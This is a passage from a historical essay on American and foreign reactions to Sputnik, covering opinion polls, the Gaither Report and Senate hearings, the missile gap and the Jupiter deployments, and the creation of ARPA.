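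Michael thought these figures showed that the public was not very worried, and the journalists and scientists he cited mostly agreed. An Associated Press reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, found that people usually responded with a grin and a joke. The astronomer Allen Hynek thought Americans felt they had lost the ball on their own 40-yard line but would still win the game. Samuel Lubell, a political analyst, was less sure. He found that people in New Jersey seemed unconcerned but had misgivings and believed the country must act to catch up.

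The numbers can also be read as showing some public concern, though not panic. Michael wrote that "only" 50 percent saw a blow to prestige, but that is half the sample, and the Opinion Research Corporation's first two groups add up to 49 percent who thought their country was behind.

Some of the calm also rested on a mistake. When the Minneapolis Star and Tribune asked Minnesotans whether the United States could put up a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet launch, 65 percent thought it could, as did 56 percent of those with a college education. It took 119 days, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2 in early November. Many of these people may have been calm because they expected an American satellite by then, rather than because they accepted Eisenhower's arguments about bombers and missile accuracy.

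### Hearing about satellites and understanding them

The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan happened to question a national sample about science six months before Sputnik's launch, and it questioned another 1,547 adults six months after. In the first survey, 54 percent of people had never heard of an earth satellite. Within a month of the launch, that share had dropped below 10 percent.

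Public understanding of satellites hardly changed after the launch. In Baltimore before the launch, about 60 percent of people had heard of satellites, but only 17 percent had a realistic idea of what one was, and about as many understood what keeps it in orbit. Michael reported that these percentages changed little afterwards, despite an immense amount of popular science writing. If he meant the 60 percent as well, this is hard to reconcile with the Michigan result, but the two studies agree that understanding changed little.

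People can learn from one headline that satellites exist, but to understand why a satellite stays up, they must grasp that it is always falling while moving sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it. The Michigan researchers found that people almost always needed a college education, along with science courses in college or high school, to put the news into a scientific context. Even many college-educated people had no clear picture of how scientists work.

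News coverage did not make up for a lack of schooling. According to Michael, reporters regularly confused science with engineering. Among people with the same education, those who used several kinds of media understood satellites better than those who used few, so the information was available to anyone who looked. But few people changed what they read or watched because of Sputnik, which had no obvious bearing on their lives.

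People who knew that a Soviet satellite was overhead, but not how launching one differed from hitting Chicago with a warhead, had to rely on someone else to explain what it meant. That might be Eisenhower, but it could also be Hotz or a senator.

### What changed by early 1958

Americans appear much more worried in later Gallup polls. American Heritage reports that half of Americans came to believe the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958, more than a third thought the Soviets could wipe out most American cities within a few hours, and one in three expected a third world war by the early 1960s.

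Half of the public thought the Soviets led in missiles, but in October 49 percent had already told the Opinion Research Corporation that America was behind, so comparing these two figures does not show that fear had soared. The questions also differed, since a person could believe that the Soviets had better rockets and still think the United States stronger overall.

The answers about ruined cities and a world war are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that a large minority had begun to connect Soviet rockets with their own safety. But a person can believe an enemy could destroy a city without expecting it to, and Americans had lived with Soviet nuclear bombers for years before Sputnik. Without a poll that asked the same question in September 1957, nobody can tell how much of this fear was new.

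Small changes in wording can also change poll results substantially. In Bauer's tariff example, the majority for the Reciprocal Trade Act disappeared when pollsters asked whether people would support it even if it hurt American firms. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003) gives a similar warning about questions on space budgets. Several of the early Sputnik polls also covered only one state or one or two cities. The Washington and Chicago sample probably overstated national concern, because Washington was the most agitated place in the country.

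Even so, public concern probably grew somewhat. People who had expected an American satellite within 30 days had good reason to change their minds after Sputnik 2 and the televised Vanguard explosion, whether or not they read editorials.

The public became more worried but did not demand a space race. Launius found only one poll in the 1960s, in October 1965, in which more than half of the public favoured continuing human exploration of the Moon. In June 1961, weeks after Kennedy proposed a landing, no majority supported paying for one.

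### Did elites make the crisis?

Yanek Mieczkowski blames "elite voices" for the crisis rather than the public. He allows that some of them sincerely believed the country was in danger, but says others saw that Eisenhower was politically vulnerable "and they pounced" (quoted in the Cornell University Press chapter).

Michael had reached much the same conclusion in 1958, saying that any trauma had occurred in Washington. He explained that this could happen without anybody planning it, because officials judged the public's mood by the amount of news coverage and by what commentators said, and so assumed the country was far more aroused than it was. Their contradictory statements then gave the newspapers more to write about. In the American Spacecraft account, which fits this explanation, the furor took several days to build while opinion-makers worked out what the launch meant for national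 security.

In *The Missile Gap*, a dissertation on the nuclear arms race as a moral panic, Gresham (2015) argues that ordinary people were already concerned about the technical gap that Sputnik seemed to show, and that interested parties then used this concern for their own ends. In this account, elites took over the panic only in the 1980s. But Gresham's period of grassroots concern runs from 1955 to 1959, which is too long to show whether the public or the newspapers reacted first in October 1957, and the early polls suggest that it was the newspapers.

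Mieczkowski's argument holds up well for October but is weaker for the winter, when a third of Americans could imagine their cities destroyed. Elite warnings may have caused some of that, since Senate hearings and leaks from a secret report on nuclear defence came in the same months. But the Soviets also launched a second satellite and an American rocket caught fire during that time, and the polls cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of these events.

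It is also easy to put too much weight on the word "panic". Mieczkowski can be right that few people panicked while half the country quietly believed the United States was behind. Washington could also act without a frightened public. It was enough that members of Congress and White House officials read the New York Times and thought it reflected the mood of the country.

### Prestige abroad

American officials had expected other countries to be impressed if the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The South China Morning Post's *When the Soviets sent Sputnik into space in 1957* (2017) reports that a document that the CIA declassified that year had forecast "incalculable international prestige" for the first nation to launch one.

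Six days after the launch, Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the first foreign reactions were "pretty somber". According to the minutes, he found the allies fairly firm, although even the best of them wanted assurance that the Soviets had not overtaken the United States. Neutral countries were congratulating themselves on their neutrality. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, was calmer and said that diplomats at the United Nations were already getting over their surprise, because each side could still annihilate the other.

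The United States Information Agency prepared an informal study of world opinion by 17 October. According to NASA's summary, the agency concluded that people widely accepted Soviet claims of scientific and technological superiority, that allies worried about a shift in the military balance, that Soviet propaganda had become much more credible, and that American prestige had suffered a severe blow. The agency added that "near-hysteria" in the United States was itself increasing concern in friendly countries.

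That last conclusion deserves more weight than the others. The agency existed to look after American prestige, and its director, Arthur Larson, had argued a week earlier for winning the next breakthroughs, so it had much more reason to say that prestige was in trouble than that Americans were making matters worse. The mechanism is also plausible, since a government in Ankara or Rome could not inspect Soviet missile bases but could see how the Americans were behaving, and would naturally suppose that they knew something. Soviet journalists helped spread the impression. A *Pravda* dispatch from New York reported that certain senators were "showing signs of hysteria".

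Foreign newspapers also reached alarming conclusions on their own. On 7 October the Manchester Guardian declared that the Soviets had clearly established a great lead in missile technology. *Korolev's Triple Play* (Harford 1997) calls this one of the earliest false predictions of a missile gap. Radio Cairo announced the death of colonialism. In the Philippines, restaurants and cinemas took the satellite's name, and one restaurant sold a Sputnik sandwich topped with an olive and four toothpicks.

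Gallup found that American prestige had fallen in six of the seven foreign cities it surveyed, and within weeks fewer people in Germany, France and Italy were enthusiastic about siding with the United States. The Globalist reports both results but not the size of the declines.

The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on the events of 1957 attributed the closer scrutiny of American power and guarantees to the combination of Soviet scientific achievements and "widely publicized initial US failures" with satellites.

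By July 1959 foreign opinion was more mixed. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of U.S. and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) found that foreign coverage of space had become more sober and that most audiences saw a close race. Western Europeans still trusted American science overall, though they thought the Soviets were ahead in space and often blamed the U.S. government for refusing a crash programme. Latin Americans generally rated the two countries about equal in space science. In India, many people now considered the Soviet Union the world's scientific leader.

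Sputnik changed opinion of the Soviet Union more lastingly than opinion of the United States. Before the launch, people in most countries had assumed that the Soviets were far from challenging the American lead in science, technology and production. American satellites later restored much of the confidence in American science, but not that assumption. Probably no number of American launches could have restored it, because the Soviets had shown that they could compete.

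Even this assessment depended partly on newspapers, which could mislead abroad as they did at home. The Turkish press celebrated American space successes and presented the United States as having overtaken the Soviets, but most students surveyed at Ankara University said the Soviet Union was ahead in space science. The agency suspected that people who depended on American protection were reassuring themselves.

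George Allen, who later directed the agency, was more pessimistic. According to Time, he told Congress that prevailing world opinion put the Soviet Union ahead in science and technology, and that it was futile for the United States to deny being in a space race. The agency's 1959 findings do not support the first claim for Western Europe or Latin America. They better support the second, because they show that foreign audiences saw almost every launch as part of a contest, however Eisenhower described it.

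### How Khrushchev learned what Sputnik was worth

Khrushchev was at dinner with Ukrainian leaders in Kiev when Korolev telephoned on the night of the launch. In *We Shocked the World*, his son Sergei remembers him coming back into the room smiling and starting to talk about rockets. The Ukrainians listened politely but wanted to return to agriculture and finance. An aide tuned a radio to the beeps, and Khrushchev listened until they faded, then went to bed. He gave a similar account in a New York Times interview, reprinted in Russian Life's *Sputnik* (2007), saying that he congratulated the engineers and "calmly went to bed".

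Boris Rauschenbakh, a former colleague of Korolev, remembered Khrushchev as less interested than Khrushchev's son Sergei did. He told Harford that Khrushchev had regarded Sputnik as "just another Korolev rocket launch". Sergei was in the room and Rauschenbakh apparently was not, but Sergei may have been kind to his father in his account. Both accounts agree that Khrushchev did not foresee Sputnik's effect abroad.

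Soviet journalists did not foresee the shock Sputnik would cause either. They waited for party orders that did not come, according to The Moscow Times' *Space Race Started With a Cosmic Blunder* (2017). Sergei Khrushchev offers a different explanation, that Soviet citizens were proud but not astonished because they already believed their country was overtaking America step by step. Americans were more shocked because they had assumed the opposite.

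After its modest first report, *Pravda* gave almost its whole front page to the satellite on 6 October. The lead column came from New York and quoted the congratulations of Joseph Kaplan, who chaired the American committee for the International Geophysical Year, instead of describing the launch. Over the following days the paper filled its pages with foreign reactions, including a long report from New York, under the headline "Russians Won the Competition". The Moscow Times dates the first full front-page treatment to 9 October, but Harford describes the contents of the 6 October issue in detail, and Sergei Khrushchev also gives 6 October. The later issue may have been the first with a large photograph of the satellite.

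Khrushchev then called Korolev to the Kremlin. According to the cosmonaut Georgi Grechko, who said he had the story from Korolev, Khrushchev admitted that nobody had expected Korolev to beat the Americans. Khrushchev asked for something new in space for the fortieth anniversary of the Revolution, about a month away. Korolev told his staff to work without special drawings or quality checks and to trust their consciences. They combined a spare copy of the first satellite with a container for a dog and launched the craft on 3 November.

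Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) says that the outcry in the American press convinced the Soviets to go ahead with Sputnik 2. The outcry probably does explain why Sputnik 2 launched so soon and carried a dog. The Soviets would have launched another satellite anyway, since they had already announced several for the International Geophysical Year and were building a much heavier scientific one. But that satellite was behind schedule, and without the foreign headlines Khrushchev would have had little reason to demand a spectacle within a month.

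American alarm at the first Sputnik had therefore helped to bring about the second, which alarmed Americans further. Before October, Korolev had to persuade generals who wanted missiles to support satellites, but now Khrushchev was asking him for them. On 6 November, with two Soviet satellites in orbit, Khrushchev told an anniversary meeting that the name Vanguard seemed to reflect the Americans' confidence that their satellite would be first.

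## The Gaither Report, the Senate hearings and the missile gap

On 7 November 1957, a panel of outside advisers told the National Security Council that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The panel had started work on fallout shelters that spring, before anyone had launched a satellite. Within three months its secret report had leaked, a Senate subcommittee had questioned generals about missiles, and Eisenhower had asked Congress for more money. Fear of a satellite had become an argument for building missiles, and that argument lasted until 1961, when a new administration found that the Soviet lead did not exist.

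### From shelters to missiles

Early in 1957 the Federal Civil Defense Administration wanted to spend $40 billion on shelters, slightly more than the annual defence budget. In April the National Security Council ordered several studies of the idea. It assigned one to a group of scientists, businessmen and retired officers under H. Rowan Gaither, a founder of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Gaither fell ill in September and Robert Sprague, who ran an electronics company, took over, but people still call the result the Gaither Report.

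According to the Cornell University Press chapter, Eisenhower asked the panel to stick to passive defence, such as shelters, and it went well beyond this. The written order, as quoted in the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, was broader and covered "various active and passive measures". Active measures include fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. The panel, officially the Security Resources Panel (1957), also wrote that it had been asked to study the deterrent value of American nuclear forces, but did not say by whom. It therefore had some authority to look beyond shelters, but it set its own priorities, and Gaither told Eisenhower on 4 November that the group had concentrated mainly on the deterrent.

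The panel moved from shelters to missiles by reasoning that preventing a war would protect cities better than any shelter could. It believed that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the bomber force that would retaliate for a Soviet attack, prevented war. Spending money to make SAC safer and stronger would therefore protect civilians more than spending it on shelters.

The panel wanted SAC to be able to get perhaps 500 bombers into the air within the warning time, and to spread its aircraft over more airfields. It also wanted to raise the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and that of intermediate-range ballistic missiles (IRBMs) from 60 to 240. IRBMs have a range of about 1,500 miles, too short to cross an ocean, so they would have to be based in allied countries. The panel wanted a significant number of them overseas by late 1958.

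These top-priority measures would cost $19 billion over five years, with just under $3 billion in the first year and $3 billion to $5 billion a year after that. Fallout shelters and better defences for cities would cost another $25 billion. In 1961, the most expensive year, the full programme would add almost $12 billion to a defence budget of about $38 billion.

The panel had much better evidence for its bomber measures than for its missile proposal. After the council meeting, Sprague privately told Eisenhower and a few others how few SAC aircraft could have taken off in time on a recent day when the force was not on alert. Soviet bombers could exploit that weakness even if the Soviet Union never built an ICBM. The panel proposed 600 American ICBMs to match a Soviet missile force that it expected but nobody had seen, and most of the argument for them depended on that force appearing.

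### What the panel left out

The historian David Snead, quoted in the Cornell chapter, criticises the panel for not asking what risks Soviet leaders were willing to take. The panel therefore proposed large spending increases without accounting for how unlikely a Soviet attack was. A panel that compares only what each side could do will struggle to say when a country has enough weapons.

The panel did discuss Soviet intentions, but it reversed the burden of proof. It wrote that it had found nothing in Soviet policy since 1945 to refute the view that the Soviets were expansionist. Even if they were, they might not have been willing to lose Moscow to gain territory.

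Snead (1997), in *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report*, concluded that the panel members' preconceptions shaped their findings as much as the evidence did. Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defence who advised the panel, however, told the National Security Council that the facts had forced the members to conclusions they were not inclined to reach. But another adviser, the banker John McCloy, admitted that he had never visited SAC's headquarters and had to take other people's word that the bombers were vulnerable. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records both remarks.

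At the same meeting, John Foster Dulles attacked the shelter programme. If Americans built shelters and the British and French could not, he said, "we could surely write off all of our European Allies." He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was more powerful than it had ever been in peacetime. He argued that more weapons would not necessarily have prevented those gains, and that money spent on weapons would not be available for the economic contest.

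Eisenhower thought the panel had neglected the economy. He said a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people, but he could not. Three days earlier, he had told Gaither's group that Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years but would not easily commit to carrying one indefinitely. He added that democracies could apparently make such efforts only in a crisis, and that he did not think "government by crisis" was the right process.

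But he had accepted some increase in spending before the panel presented its report to the council, and well before the report leaked. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he told the same group that a rise above $38 billion was inevitable, because prices alone had gone up 6 percent since the Pentagon settled on that figure.

### The leak

Eisenhower closed the council meeting by saying it would be interesting to see how long the morning's business could stay secret. Several panel members reportedly wanted to publish the report "to alert the people", but Eisenhower overruled them, according to the National Guardian (1958), a left-wing weekly. News of a mysterious defence study soon spread around Washington, according to Time's *The Price of Life*. On 25 November the White House confirmed that the panel existed and named its members.

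The Washington Post published a summary of the Gaither Report on 20 December, and the New York Herald Tribune followed two days later. The Post's reporter, Chalmers Roberts, wrote that the panel had found the United States "in the gravest danger in its history" and on its way to becoming a second-class power. He added that many of those who worked on the report had been appalled and even frightened by what they learned. He probably heard this from people rather than reading it in the report.

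Roberts exaggerated the danger but did not invent it. The panel had written that the United States could at that moment make a decisive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and could do so even after a surprise attack once SAC was on proper alert. It suggested that this might be the best time to negotiate, because the American position might never be so strong again. It thought the worst danger was a year or two away. But Gaither had also told Eisenhower that an enemy could knock out the bombers on the ground "today".

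The Press (1957), a New Zealand newspaper, reported on 30 December that the White House had replied that claims of present weakness were "completely contrary to the report". This reply was only partly true, and neither readers nor most senators could check it. Lyndon Johnson said in early January that he and his staff had met White House officials ten times without getting the document. The government did not declassify it until 1973.

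Because the report stayed secret, the public knew it only through newspaper summaries. Readers learned that distinguished men had seen the secret evidence and were frightened, but not that the panel had simply assumed a Soviet attack was likely enough to plan around, or that the president's own advisers had answered the report. Publishing it would also have alarmed people, but it would have shown critics which recommendations depended on Soviet missiles that nobody had seen.

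Other reports soon added to the pressure. On 5 January 1958 a panel funded by the Rockefeller Brothers Fund announced that the United States was rapidly losing its military lead. Two weeks later Johnson disclosed that a secret Johns Hopkins University study called for even more money than the Gaither and Rockefeller groups wanted, according to the LBJ Library's *1958 Chronology* (2025).

### Why Johnson held the hearings

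Symington had called for an inquiry within hours of Sputnik's launch. He had a good claim to run one, as a former secretary of the Air Force who had already led a Senate inquiry into air power. That earlier inquiry found that the country had too few long-range jet bombers and no programme to build enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings*. Much of the worry about bombers in those years came from a supposed Soviet lead that also turned out not to exist.

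Symington wanted the full Armed Services Committee to investigate. Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader and Symington's main rival for the 1960 presidential nomination, arranged for his own Preparedness Subcommittee to do it instead. Symington wanted to blame Eisenhower, and many Republicans wanted to blame Truman. If Johnson kept his inquiry bipartisan, both sides would seem to be playing politics with national security, and he would look presidential.

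Johnson's interest in this was recent. Time noted that he had been "trumpeting economy only last summer". But Sputnik may have changed his mind, and he used the issue carefully. His subcommittee eventually approved its 17 recommendations unanimously, which it would probably not have done if he had used the hearings to attack the president.

The hearings opened on 25 November with Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb. In four hours of testimony, he said the Soviets were ahead in ballistic missiles and roughly level in aircraft and radar. He also asked the senators to imagine that the Russians controlled the weather and could change the rainfall over America. Time's *Unpleasant Information* reports that Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research in the Second World War, asked for unified military planning. John Hagen said his project, Vanguard,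 might have matched or beaten Sputnik if it had been given a higher priority.

General James Doolittle asked for better schools and a military staff to help the defence secretary settle disputes between the services. He had sat on the Gaither panel's advisory committee, and the panel had recommended a similar staff. So although the White House refused to hand over the report, some of its ideas reached the subcommittee through people who had worked on it.

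In January the generals testified, mostly in closed session. Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, said the administration had refused to speed up the ICBM programmes as much as it could and should. Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile work, said the factories could make more Thors and Atlases than the budget allowed. The Air Force then made Schriever's secret testimony public. Johnson was angry, and said that to "knock some heads together" might produce more missiles than reorganising the Pentagon would.

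Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the subcommittee on 14 January that the public had reached the "mistaken conclusion" that the United States was militarily inferior. The Pentagon cut his testimony so clumsily before releasing it that he seemed to be blaming the subcommittee for the mistake. It restored the missing words after Congress protested, but by then the argument had shifted to the censorship.

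Johnson gave his conclusions before the hearings had finished. On 7 January he told Democratic senators that the country was in an "urgent race" more important than the missile race, because whoever won it would be "masters of infinity" with "total control over the earth". He complained that the government had been making decisions about space within its annual budget. His aide George Reedy recalled in the Space Settlement Institute's *George Reedy Interview* (1992) that another aide, Horace Busby, had written the speech.

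Johnson's claim about space was much more speculative than the argument about missiles, which concerned weapons that engineers were building. It was closer to Teller's warning about the weather than to the generals' testimony about production lines. But it was good politics, because Symington was already the Senate's best-known critic on bombers and missiles, and no senator had yet made space his issue. In February, Johnson became chairman of a new Senate committee on space.

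### What each side stood to gain

Democrats could use the missile issue to attack Eisenhower, whose military reputation had been his greatest strength. Republicans could answer that Truman had wasted the years after the war, and von Braun helped them by saying that the country had no ballistic missile programme worth mentioning between 1945 and 1951. In a speech on 20 January, Sherman Adams accused the Democrats of "politicking with national defense". Johnson told his colleagues to ignore the accusation because he thought Adams was trying to raise Republican spirits before the congressional elections.

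All three armed services had missiles to promote. The Air Force was building two ICBMs, Atlas and Titan, and an IRBM called Thor. The Army had a rival IRBM, Jupiter, and the Navy was developing the submarine-launched Polaris. Eisenhower wanted to save money by dropping the weaker of the competing projects. He also wanted to build few of the early liquid-fuelled missiles, which crews had to fuel just before launch, because solid-fuelled ones would soon make them obsolete.

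Sputnik made it much harder to cancel a missile program. An official who canceled the Jupiter missile in the winter of 1957 would have seemed to be cutting missiles while the Soviets were ahead. Witnesses and senators complained repeatedly about rivalry between the services, but the easiest way to show urgency was to give each service more money.

Individual officers had their own motives. Lieutenant General James Gavin, the head of Army research and a critic of the missile programme, announced in January that he would retire. He told the subcommittee that the Army was no longer considering him for promotion. The Army then offered him a guaranteed promotion if he stayed, but he refused, saying he could not stop the Army's decline. Newspapers disagreed about whether he acted from principle or ambition.

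### The money

On the day of Johnson's speech, Eisenhower asked Congress for an extra $1.26 billion for the current year to expand missile production and improve SAC. In a House debate later that month, preserved in a CIA file (1958), Gerald Ford of Michigan remarked on how much the mood had changed since the previous May, when the House was considering that year's military budget, which Congress went on to cut. The new bill included more than $1 billion for warning systems and for speeding up the Atlas, Thor, Jupiter and Polaris missiles.

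Robert Sikes of Florida thought this far too moderate and wanted a crash programme where engineers knew enough to justify one. He quoted Neil McElroy, the new defence secretary, as saying that the Pentagon had simply moved everything in the bill forward from the 1959 budget. The bill therefore did more to speed up planned spending than to fund new kinds of weapon. Johnson also wanted more. "We may have to initiate it here," he told a closed session of his subcommittee, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Senator’s Evidence On U.S. Air “Initiative”*.

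Eisenhower eventually accepted about $2 billion in extra spending, roughly 5 percent of the defence budget. The Cornell chapter suggests that he could count this as a victory because the panel had asked for considerably more. That is reasonable, though he had expected some increase anyway. The alarm sped up a build-up that he had already started. Annual missile spending was $1.4 billion before Sputnik flew, and all four missiles in the bill predate the satellite.

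Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the Gaither panel. The foreword to *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), the congressional Joint Committee on Defense Production's reprint of the report, calls the rise in spending slight and finds no other immediate effect on strategic forces. Snead's *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* argues that the panel gave the government a blueprint for waging the Cold War. Both can be right, because Kennedy later paid for many of the measures that Eisenhower had declined. George Runkle, an Army historian, notes in the Army War College's War Room that the government most quickly adopted proposals that were already under way and cost little, such as keeping more bombers on alert. The nationwide shelter programme, the original reason for the study, never received the money.

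### The missile gap

The panel had some evidence when it wrote that the Soviets had "probably surpassed us" in developing ICBMs. By November 1957 the Soviets had flown one over its full range, and the Americans had not. But the panel wrongly assumed that this lead in testing would soon become a large lead in weapons.

Official forecasts rose quickly. In December 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs by mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Kennedy, then a senator running for re-election, used the phrase "missile gap" in a speech that month. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

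| Date of figure | What it describes | Soviet ICBMs | American ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | Planned first American force | – | 80 |
| November 1957 | Force the Gaither panel wanted | – | 600 |
| August 1958 | Intelligence forecast for 1961–62 | 500 | – |
| October 1959 | Columnist Joseph Alsop's forecast for 1963 | 1,500 | 130 |
| 1961 | Count after satellite photography | about 10 | 57 |
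| 1967 | American missiles in service | – | 1,054 |

The U-2 photographs showed no large Soviet deployment, but General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force argued that the missiles were in places the aircraft had not covered. In January 1960 Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that the Soviets had no crash programme. Air Force officials disagreed and thought the Soviets might have more than 800 ICBMs by 1963. A week later the Washington Post reported a figure of over 1,000. The Air Force may well have believed its numbers, but it would also build and operate any ICBMs the United States bought in response.

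Symington accused the administration of manipulating the estimates to mislead the public. He had passed the Air Force's figures to Kennedy, according to Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's defence secretary. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower would not refute him publicly because that could expose the U-2, so in July he arranged for military and intelligence officials to brief Kennedy and Johnson in private. Kennedy kept using the issue, and historians still debate whether the briefings failed to convince him or he found the gap too useful to give up.

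Within weeks of taking office, McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, went through photographs from the new Corona satellites, looking for R-7 launchers, which were too large to hide easily. They found none. When reporters asked about the missile gap in February 1961, McNamara said that "there isn't any, or if there is, it's in our favor". By September the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to no more than 25 Soviet ICBMs. The real number was lower and may have been only four. The Soviets had decided to wait for better missiles because the R-7 could take up to 20 hours to prepare for launch.

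The American build-up continued after the missile gap proved to be false. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs, far more than the 600 that Eisenhower had thought excessive. McNamara settled on a force of this size partly because the Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted a larger one. Fear of a Soviet lead that did not exist had helped to create an arms race, and the Soviet Union built up its own force and passed the American total around 1970.

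Johnson had chaired the Senate hearings that helped bring about the buildup. In 1967, as president, he told an audience that satellite photographs had shown the old guesses to be far too high. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said.

### The Jupiters

The IRBMs were the only American ballistic missiles that could threaten the Soviet Union before the ICBMs were ready. In December 1957 Eisenhower went to Paris and offered them to the NATO allies, hoping to reassure governments shaken by Sputnik. The allies accepted the idea in principle, but most did not want the missiles on their own territory. Britain, which had discussed hosting missiles with Washington before Sputnik, took 60 Thors. Italy agreed to take 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15. The total of 105 was well short of the 240 the Gaither panel had wanted.

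Jupiter was a poor deterrent. It stood in the open, within range of Soviet aircraft and missiles, and its crew had to fuel it before launch. A Soviet first strike would probably have destroyed it, so it was most useful to a side that fired first, and Soviet planners had reason to notice this. Eisenhower also saw a political danger. In 1959, when officials were considering missiles for Greece, he remarked that Americans would be gravely concerned if Mexico or Cuba began to receive missiles from the communists.

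By the time the Jupiters in Turkey were ready, in late 1961 and early 1962, the missile gap was gone and better American missiles were on the way. But cancelling the deployment would have offended Turkey and might have looked like weakness towards Khrushchev, so the United States went ahead.

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, and he needed a quick way to offset the American lead in long-range missiles, which Gilpatric had publicized in a speech in October 1961. He also resented the Jupiters, and later recalled thinking that the Americans should learn how it felt to have enemy missiles pointed at them. The Jupiters were probably not his main reason, but he could cite them as a precedent and ask for their removal in exchange for withdrawing his own missiles.

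On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would be gone within four or five months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

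Runkle credits the Gaither panel with foreseeing that the years from 1961 to 1963 "could be a very critical period". The Cuban missile crisis did fall in those years, but the panel had also urged the government to put intermediate-range ballistic missiles overseas as fast as possible, and the Jupiter missiles deployed in Turkey became part of the crisis. The United States removed them in April 1963, about a year after the last of them became operational.

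## ARPA and the reorganisation of defence research

Sputnik sped up the missile programmes and also gave Eisenhower a chance to change who decided what the armed services built, which he had wanted to do for years.

Neil McElroy became secretary of defence on 9 October 1957, five days after the launch. He came from the soap company Procter & Gamble and was new to government. The armed services all told him they had a claim to space. Army officers described the Moon as high ground that the Army should take, and the Navy considered space above the oceans a natural extension of the sea.

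### Rivalry and surprise

Nobody had settled which service would operate future weapons, and the service that developed one first had the best chance of keeping it. The Army and the Air Force had therefore developed rival missiles, Jupiter and Thor. They were also spending about $40 million a year on separate missile defences. McElroy wanted to prevent the same duplication in satellites.

He also wanted to avoid another technical surprise. His predecessor, Charles Wilson, had made researchers show that their work served a definite military mission, and had opposed satellites as a waste. Under that rule, an idea that did not fit any service's mission could easily go unfunded, however important it later became.

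It is unclear who first proposed a separate agency. Charles Thomas, the president of the chemical company Monsanto, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence urged McElroy to create one that autumn. McElroy may also have been copying Procter & Gamble, where a small research group had reported directly to him. Killian said later that nobody at the White House had invented the idea. Like the Army's satellite, the proposal was partly prepared before Sputnik gave anyone a reason to adopt it. In 1954 a House subcommittee had recommended something similar, a programme of basic research run from the defence secretary's office.

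On 20 November McElroy told Congress that he planned an agency to run satellite research, perhaps missile defence, and eventually "the vast weapon systems of the future". He soon named it the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA).

### How the services resisted

McElroy's draft charter for ARPA would have let the agency manage projects, sign contracts and run laboratories until a weapon was ready for use. The services objected within two days. The Army, the Navy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to limit the agency to satellites and missile defence, and tried to remove the words "manage" and "operate". On 6 December the Joint Chiefs formally refused to agree to the plan. While McElroy was in Europe that month, the Air Force set up its own directorate for space and missile defence, but he made the service withdraw it. General Schriever then told senators that ARPA would be "a very great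 mistake".

The Air Force reasonably argued that the people who will use a weapon should be involved in developing it from the start. But McElroy had little reason to think the services would cooperate without a stronger authority over them. A former assistant secretary for research testified that the services had refused to give him information about their projects.

Eisenhower settled the matter in January, when he said of the services' disputes that "America wants them stopped". Congress still nearly blocked the agency. Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, doubted that McElroy could create it on his own authority, and resented that the administration had asked a different committee for the money. The compromise law let the secretary run advanced projects but did not name ARPA. It also gave him authority for only one year over space projects assigned by the president,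 which left Congress free to choose civilian control later.

McElroy issued ARPA's founding directive on 7 February 1958. It named no field of research and made the agency responsible for whatever advanced projects the secretary of defense chose to assign. ARPA could sign contracts and, where the law allowed, build its own laboratories, but McElroy had assured the military services that it would normally use theirs.

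*ARPA is born*, a web page by the agency, now called DARPA, lists ARPA's first three fields as space, missile defence and solid rocket propellants. Defense Media Network lists nuclear test detection instead of propellants. DARPA's list fits 1958 better, because ARPA received the propellant work that June and test detection only in 1959.

ARPA had about $50 million for its first few months. For the fiscal year that began in July 1958, Congress voted $520 million, the most the agency received in any of its first seventeen years. Missile defence took $157 million and reconnaissance satellites $152 million. The total was still less than 2 percent of the defence budget, and part of it was money moved from the services' accounts to ARPA's. ARPA passed $57 million straight back to the Army for its Nike-Zeus missile-defence system.

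### Killian and the science committee

Eisenhower had less trouble bringing scientists into the White House. On 15 October 1957 he met a committee of scientists that advised the Office of Defense Mobilization and told them he had often felt the need for such help. In November he appointed Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as his science adviser, and he then turned the committee into the President's Science Advisory Committee.

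Killian was not a scientist, but he had worked with scientists on defence problems for years. In June 1956 he had told a Senate inquiry that the country needed more basic research, more scientists and engineers, and a way of developing weapons that did not follow the old boundaries between the services. Eisenhower adopted most of this programme after Sputnik.

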